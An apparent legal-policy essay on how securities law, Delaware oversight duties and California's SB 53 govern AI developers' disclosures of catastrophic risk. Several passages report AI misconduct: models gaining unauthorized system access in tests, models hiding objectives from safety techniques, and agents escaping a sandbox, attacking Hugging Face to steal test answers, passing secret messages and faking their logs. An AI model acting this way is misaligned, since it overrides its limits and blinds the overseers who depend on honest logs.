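An expected loss of $1.75 billion may not be material here. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a case summary, reads the decision as multiplying probability by magnitude. If a court did only that, the expected loss would be 0.1% of the company's value, a tenth of a 1% move in the share price on an ordinary day. But the Court wrote of balancing the two, and its remark about a small company's death suggests that investors may care about total ruin even when it is unlikely. However, almost every company has some remote chance of ruin, and the Court gave no minimum probability.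 A developer going public would be rash to leave the risk out, since a warning would do it little harm and section 11 covers omissions.

A specific finding can be material even if the general danger is already in the filing. If a new test raised the estimated chance of the attack from 0.1% to 2%, the expected loss would rise to $35 billion. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, either. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of the cold remedy Zicam had received reports that users lost their sense of smell, and argued that these were immaterial because they were not statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court let the investors' suit proceed and, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011) explains, refused to make statistical significance the test. A developer therefore can't rely on the 5% cutoff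 that is conventional in discrimination cases to decide when it can ignore a few worrying results.

Some investors have a financial interest in what happens to people outside the company. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of businesses would lose far more in a pandemic than its stake in one developer is worth. The test in *Basic* does not easily account for such losses, because it weighs an event against the activity of the company whose shares are at issue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, says materiality has traditionally concerned a company's performance and the investor's economic return, and Atkins similarly emphasizes financial materiality. Such a standard may help explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings almost never covered harms to society at large.

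### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A warning about a risk can be a half-truth. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that such problems could occur but did not mention the flaw. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a shareholder lawsuit proceed. It held that warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it has already happened.

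The court applied the same reasoning to Facebook in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected information about their friends. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that the quiz's developer had sold data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data, and the firm said it had. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook described misuse of users' data by outsiders as something that might happen. Newspapers revealed in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica still had the data, and Facebook's shares fell nearly 7% on the next trading day, according to the trial court in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026).

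One of the three appeal judges, Patrick Bumatay, dissented on this point and did not think the shareholders had shown that the warnings were fraudulent. His view has some merit, since a risk factor is about the future and readers may not take it as a report on the past. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the shareholders, arguing in a brief that a risk factor can falsely imply that the danger has not yet materialized. The Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case without a decision, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies to developers based in California. The shareholders have yet to prove their case, and in February 2026, almost eight years after the share price fell, the trial court was still deciding which of their claims could proceed.

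An AI developer's risk warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as hypothetical. A warning that someone "could" use a model to build a biological weapon is accurate if nobody has. But if a company warns that users "may" get around its safeguards when it knows that several already have and obtained dangerous instructions, that is close to what Facebook did, provided the episodes are material. After the Facebook ruling, the legal publisher Conventus Law published advice that companies should check their risk factors for hypothetical wording about things that have already occurred. To follow this advice, whoever drafts the filing has to find out what has gone wrong.

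A claim under Rule 10b-5 depends on what the company knew or recklessly ignored, so, perversely, a developer that never looks for misuse is harder to sue than one that looks and finds it. Section 11 removes some of this advantage because the company itself cannot use ignorance as a defense, but it covers only the registration statement.

### Vague praise and predictions

Developers often say that they take safety seriously. Courts usually treat such statements as immaterial puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. More specific statements carry more risk. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit revived shareholders' claims over assurances that users controlled who could see their data, but not over statements about the company's general goals of transparency and control. A developer probably won't be liable to shareholders for saying that safety is its highest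 priority, but it risks liability if it says its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons and the figure is wrong. Statements made to customers also fall under consumer protection law, which has its own tests.

Vague statements can be grounds for a lawsuit when a company relies on them heavily enough. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors about its commitment to safety and its low accident rate. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers, and its share price fell. A federal judge let the shareholders' suit go forward, and it later settled for $265 million. The settlement compensated investors for the fall in the share price, while the miners' families had to rely on other laws.

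Phrasing a claim as an opinion does not always protect it either. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect the company to have a better basis for that opinion. A developer that said in its Form S-1 that it believed its safeguards were effective could likewise mislead investors if it had never tested them. This comes close to requiring the developer to test its safeguards, but it could also comply by leaving the claim out.

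Predictions get more protection than statements about the present. Under a safe harbor that Congress created in 1995, a public company can defeat a private suit over a forward-looking statement if it identified the statement as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. The safe harbor can protect a prediction such as "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models", but not a claim about the present such as "our safeguards block requests for weapons". Because meaningful warnings can defeat a suit over a prediction, companies have another reason to list many risks.

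The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so a developer cannot use it for predictions in its IPO registration statement. Judges have developed a similar doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which can still help a company whose predictions came with specific warnings. Neither the safe harbor nor this doctrine protects a false statement about tests the company has already run.

### The safety facts a developer must disclose

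A developer that sells shares to the public must disclose the danger of catastrophic misuse if it is material to the business. It must also disclose material facts that contradict what it has told investors, such as a failed test of a safeguard it has described as reliable, or a serious incident of a kind it has called hypothetical. If someone steals its model, it must report the theft within four business days of concluding that the loss is material.

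A developer can usually keep other safety information private. No SEC rule requires it to publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, estimate how many people an attack might kill, or report an attempted misuse that has no financial significance. After the developer's first registration statement, investors may be unable to sue under Rule 10b-5 even over a material safety fact that it wrongly left out, unless the omission made something it said misleading. The Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie* that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, so enforcement would depend largely on whether the commission chose to act.

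Securities law also does little about a danger that the company has fully disclosed. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a majority owner forced out the minority shareholders at a price they considered far too low. The Supreme Court held that this was not fraud under Rule 10b-5 because the owner had not deceived anyone. Tobacco companies have continued to sell cigarettes while warning investors for decades about lawsuits over the diseases smoking causes.

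In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the risk factors they might write. In the opening line, the company declined to guarantee that its products would not cause civilization to collapse. A real filing could include that sentence and satisfy Item 105 if it also explained how the collapse would affect the shares. Directors also have separate duties of oversight under state corporate law.

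## What AI developers have told investors, and whether disclosure changes conduct

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The statement's risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Many describe ordinary problems such as losing key staff or running short of computing power, but some concern catastrophic harm.

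### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also says its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Because it acknowledges past circumvention, this disclosure avoids the problem in the Facebook case, where the company described misuse that had already happened as merely possible.

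Anthropic reports past incidents as well as possible risks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

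Two further warnings concern Anthropic's ability to notice such problems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Investors who take these warnings seriously should put less weight on the company's future assurances.

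Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

In the first amendment to its Form S-1, on November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and crossing it would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Investors learned of this important development before the shares went on sale, but the extra rules come from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can revise. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17.

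The commitments are weaker than the warnings. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a team examines each new model for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Based on the results, Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee safety. Under the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an outside trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In most cases, then, the person who decides whether to delay a release is also responsible for the lost revenue.

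### Candid or understated

Mills calls Anthropic's filing an "unusually candid" warning. The filing's reports of actual break-ins and failed safeguards are better evidence of candor than its length, since Anthropic could have discussed both only in general terms. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, but Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400. Length is poor evidence of candor because Section 11 imposes liability for omissions, which gives lawyers a strong reason to add warnings.

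In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic understates the danger of AI. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. The best-known sentence in the filing supports him, because in it Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, about catastrophic risks to humanity, without saying whether its management shares them. Yet, as Nolan points out, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

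Anthropic told investors far more about catastrophe than companies normally do, but in much milder language than its own people use. In September, Semafor reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

The State of AI, a commentary site, suggests that understating the danger could be the greater legal risk for Anthropic, since a senior safety researcher has publicly contradicted the company. This seems doubtful, because investors could read the researcher's views before they bought shares and would struggle to show that Anthropic hid anything. An internal document that contradicted the filing would be much more dangerous to Anthropic.

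Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's IPO filing covers only AI's risks to its shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes a second document on harm to everyone else. He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. His objection is really to the law, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose only risks to the investment.

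Disclosing risks can also expose a developer to legal claims. Anthropic warns investors in a filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and one lawsuit already quotes that filing.

### Other developers' filings

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public earlier in 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in a document of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Those 38 pages also had to cover SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

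OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement and had not decided when to list its shares, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, outsiders cannot compare what the two companies say about the same dangers.

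Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years and cover AI in their annual reports. Alphabet warned in its report for 2018 that AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges that might hurt its brands. Meta warned in its report for 2023 that people might find the output of its AI systems offensive, biased or harmful. Neither warning is nearly as severe as Anthropic's statement about weapons. Materiality may partly explain the difference, since both companies earn most of their money from advertising and an AI disaster would threaten a smaller share of their business than of Anthropic's.

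### Enforcement so far

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", its term for exaggerated claims about AI.

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had no such capability | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
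| Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | Settled in January 2025 with no fine |
| Nate, a private shopping-app company | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Contract workers did it by hand | SEC and prosecutors charged the founder in April 2025 |

In each case, the company allegedly claimed that its technology did something it did not. A developer that invented a success rate for its safeguards against weapons requests would be doing much the same thing.

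Shareholders have brought more of these cases than the SEC. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 15 new class actions over AI claims in 2024, up from 7 the year before. Most such suits concern performance or revenue. Upstart's shareholders, for example, sued over its claims about how well its lending model would adapt to changes in the economy, and in 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of the case proceed. In a suit more closely related to safety, Tesla's shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated how safe its driver-assistance software was, but a federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in September 2024.

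None of these cases concerned catastrophic misuse, and no other SEC action or shareholder suit seems to have done so. Shareholders would usually have to wait for a loss before suing, and the SEC's AI cases so far have been about simple lies that were easy to check. It would be much harder to establish whether a developer honestly described its defenses against biological weapons.

### How a warning might affect safety

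A warning to investors can affect safety if writing it makes the company find out more about its own products, or if investors and insurers respond to it.

Before Anthropic could tell investors that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, someone had to record the incidents and pass them to the people drafting the filing. The 22 banks underwriting the offering also had reason to ask questions. But Anthropic already had a system for reporting on risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and said it had no plans to release a stronger internal model. A developer that had never written such a report would probably learn more from preparing a registration statement.

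Investors can press for changes, as New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, did in October. Levine, who oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets, urged Anthropic to postpone its offering until it had resolved concerns about safety and governance, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He warned that a catastrophic incident after the listing could badly damage the share price. The company opened talks with him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026), but went public the next month.

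At about the same time, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee so it could assess the risks. In September, Amodei had proposed putting outside auditors inside leading labs, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 noted in *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). The timing suggests that Anthropic was carrying out this earlier plan rather than responding to Levine. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing the company to these evaluators, while making its other proposals for pacing AI development depend on the rest of the industry.

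Share prices can also discourage safety work. A delay for safety testing costs revenue this quarter, while the catastrophe it might prevent would probably not happen that soon. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, signed a statement criticizing this plan the day before the shares began trading. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Disclosure has not made Anthropic abandon the activity it warns about, and investors who bought shares for the growth it promises have little reason to ask it to.

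Insurers might do better, because they lose money when a customer causes harm. An insurer could charge a developer less if it tested its safeguards well, or refuse to cover one that did not. *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's study of the insurance that companies buy for their directors, concluded that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Some insurers have chosen to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording for January 2026 that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. And if Anthropic is right that the whole industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, insurers have no reason to care about losses above the amount they cover.

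### Directors' duty to watch for central risks

Directors of a Delaware corporation, such as Anthropic, must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting problems to the board, or if they deliberately ignore the one they have. Carelessness alone is not a breach, and shareholders seldom win these cases.

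*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes sue directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream company, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to seek outside money on terms that hurt its shareholders. A shareholder obtained the board's records and sued the directors. His complaint alleged that managers had received repeated warnings, yet the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report contamination and no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

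The same argument succeeded at an early stage against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

For a company that sells only AI models, dangerous behavior by those models is arguably as central a risk as listeria is for an ice cream maker. A board that had never asked about it would have difficulty defending itself, especially after approving a registration statement that warned of catastrophe. This is the strongest link between disclosure and conduct, because the filing makes it hard for directors to later claim they did not know the risk was central.

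But the duty does not require directors to choose the safer course. A board that has a safety committee, receives regular reports and keeps minutes showing that it discussed them has done much to protect itself from liability, even if it then approves a risky release. Anthropic already has a safety committee.

The SolarWinds case suggests that *Caremark* would be harder to apply to misuse. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's software in 2020 and used it to attack its customers. Shareholders accused the directors of ignoring cybersecurity, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022. The board's oversight had been poor, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company broke any law on cybersecurity. Criminals caused the damage, as they would if someone used an AI model to make a weapon. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast,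 worked under detailed federal safety rules. Shareholders would have a better case against a developer that broke a statute on frontier AI than against one that merely took a large risk.

These suits also tend to come late, since shareholders bring them on the company's behalf to recover what it has already lost. Any damages go to the company, not to the families of the people who died.

### What public benefit status adds

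Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose as well as to profit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as about to become the most valuable company of this kind. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

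Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who want to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Twitter's directors could hardly have refused such a high offer just because they thought Musk would be bad for public debate, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have given that reason some weight. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can hold back a profitable model for the sake of people outside the company.

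The law does not specify how much weight directors must give those people. The balancing duty is very easy to meet, because an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest satisfies it as long as at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors in a large developer could meet that threshold, since $2 million is only about a millionth of a company worth $1.75 trillion. People who might be killed in an attack could not sue unless they also owned shares. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit, but Delaware law does not require it to publish the report or have outsiders verify it.

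Anthropic has added a safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and directly elect three of its seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders cast 50.1% of those votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control, so it may lack a majority in a dispute with the founders. Gadinis points out that the trust also cannot make day-to-day decisions, and would have to go to the trouble of replacing directors if it disagreed with management.

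The trust's terms are harder for outside shareholders to enforce than the balancing duty. Sharma reports that to sue, they need at least 10% of certain voting shares, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Even New York City's pension funds would probably need other shareholders to join them to reach that level. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but outside shareholders cannot count on any of them to do so.

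### What happened when mines had to report

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can change conduct comes from mining. After the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's mine, Congress required companies that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, and to report any imminent danger found by an inspector within four business days. The federal mine-safety agency had already been publishing these records on its website, so the companies' reports mostly repeated public information.

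Hans Christensen and colleagues used this to measure the effect of disclosure in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. The comparison removes anything that affected all mines equally, such as stricter inspections. If injuries fell from 100 to 80 a year in the first group and from 100 to 92 in the second, for example, the effect would be:

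1 − 0.80/0.92 ≈ 13%

The study found that injuries fell by that amount and citations for safety violations fell by 11%. The mines' labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners gave up some output for safety.

One obvious weakness of the study is that Massey was a listed company, so its disaster may have frightened other listed companies more than private ones. But the researchers also looked at share prices and mutual fund holdings, and concluded that investors had become more aware of safety problems. This matters for AI because much of what Anthropic told investors was already public too. Repeating known risks in a financial report can apparently have an effect if it draws investors' attention to them.

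The same 2010 law required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Congress hoped this would cut off money to armed groups. Companies surveyed their suppliers and filed reports, though many could not tell where their minerals came from. In 2024, GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. It found that the rule was associated with the spread of violence around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easy to carry and hard to trace.

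The difference seems to come from how much the companies controlled. A mine owner can repair a roof or train its workers, while an electronics company is many steps away from an armed group in the Congo. AI misuse is somewhere in between, because the developer controls its safeguards but not the person trying to defeat them, or what that person can get from another company's model.

AI also lacks a measure like the injury counts that made the mining rule useful. Mine injuries are common enough to count, federal rules define them the same way for every mine, and managers can see within months whether a change has helped. If one mine averages 20 injuries a year and a similar mine averages 40, a single year's figures will rank them correctly more than 99% of the time.

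A catastrophe gives investors almost nothing to count. Take two developers, one with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other with a 2% chance. The probability of ten years without one is:

- safer developer: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%
- more dangerous developer: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The second company is twenty times as dangerous, but both will usually have a perfect record after a decade. An investor, lender or insurer looking only at that record could not tell them apart.

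Because catastrophes are rare, developers would have to report something more frequent, such as how often skilled testers get past a model's safeguards. This figure could be as useful as injury counts only if every developer used the same tests, preferably run by outsiders. Investors would also have to trust that a lower failure rate in tests meant a lower chance of disaster. The SEC does not require developers to publish any such figure.

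## Transparency statutes and the rules against false safety claims

Before any law required it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A developer that ignored its framework could expect criticism but probably not a fine. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

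### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to these large developers.

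The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. If a user asks about altering a virus and the model repeats a passage from a published paper, the exclusion applies. If the model combines scattered papers into a working procedure and corrects the user's mistakes, its help probably falls within the definition, because the statute covers "expert-level assistance" with biological weapons. A fall in share prices, the main harm that securities law addresses, does not count toward the billion dollars of property damage that can make an incident catastrophic.

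### How a promise becomes a duty

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. This requires the developer to follow the framework as well as disclose it. If a developer states in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, it breaks the law by skipping the test, even if the model is harmless.

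The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, whom it asks to check its work, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. But the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each subject. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

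A weak safety framework can satisfy SB 53, and a precise one exposes its developer to more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen in tests by outside experts, and another promises to "consider relevant assessments" before each release. Both have addressed the subject, but the attorney general could prove a breach of the first promise with a test report, while the second developer could release almost anything after discussing the assessments. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings impose no duty.

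Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would run some risk of violating the statute's ban on misleading statements about compliance, since the old framework would still be on its website.

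Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each release, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that leading developers already published with new models. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

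| Requirement | Who must meet it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Implement and follow it | Large frontier developers | Conduct, though the developer chooses the content |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Disclosure |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers | Disclosure |
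| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Let safety staff report dangers without punishment | All frontier developers | Conduct |

### False statements, whistleblowers and fines

The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models and about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike investor fraud, a violation does not require that anyone bought shares or lost money. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, which gives it some reason to check a claim before publishing it.

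An outsider will seldom know whether a claim is false, so the statute relies partly on employees. It protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

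Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer on an unrelated team who notices a danger does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a developer with a weak framework can create a serious danger without violating anything.

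Large developers must also let safety staff report anonymously inside the company and share those reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. This requirement could matter more than the fines, because a director who deliberately ignored such a report would be more exposed to an oversight suit like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

The fines are small. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion, although the statute does not define a single violation, so a long series of breaches might cost more. The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents and tell the truth, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do either.

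### An attack that did not have to be reported

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and went after Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

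SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The statute lists four kinds of incident, and three require harm that has already happened, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the first two conditions but doubt it met the last, since nobody was hurt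 and the financial harm was limited.

They were writing in July, and the evidence of deception has since grown stronger. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A model that falsifies its logs is clearly interfering with monitoring. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met is still arguable, but the statute lists a cyberattack without human supervision as one route to catastrophe, and these agents carried one out. Snow's answer now looks less secure than it did when he gave it.

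Another problem with the rule is that a developer must report an incident only if it shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, yet the state needs the report to judge whether it does. Even a required report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

Another gap is that SB 53, a law written to prevent catastrophes, requires a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A rule written to protect investors is stricter on this point, and may require a listed developer to tell its shareholders about the same theft within four business days.

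Public information about the attack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

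State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify", but so far the state has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. They say the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, and that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

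### Models below the compute threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If so, many of the world's most capable models are not frontier models under California law.

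SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers) or other material modification the developer applies afterward. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. Another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning later would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the updated model would be covered.

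This rule probably does not extend SB 53 to the Claude models Kaplan had in mind. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also does not expressly mention the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data with another model, which could be substantial.

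Training one covered model makes a company a frontier developer, apparently permanently, since the definition includes anyone who "has trained" one. Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, not all, and another LessWrong commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's largest models did exceed the threshold. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but its smaller models are still not frontier models. The framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports all concern "frontier models", so a developer with one model above the threshold and five below it owes a transparency report for only one. Only the whistleblower rules extend to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

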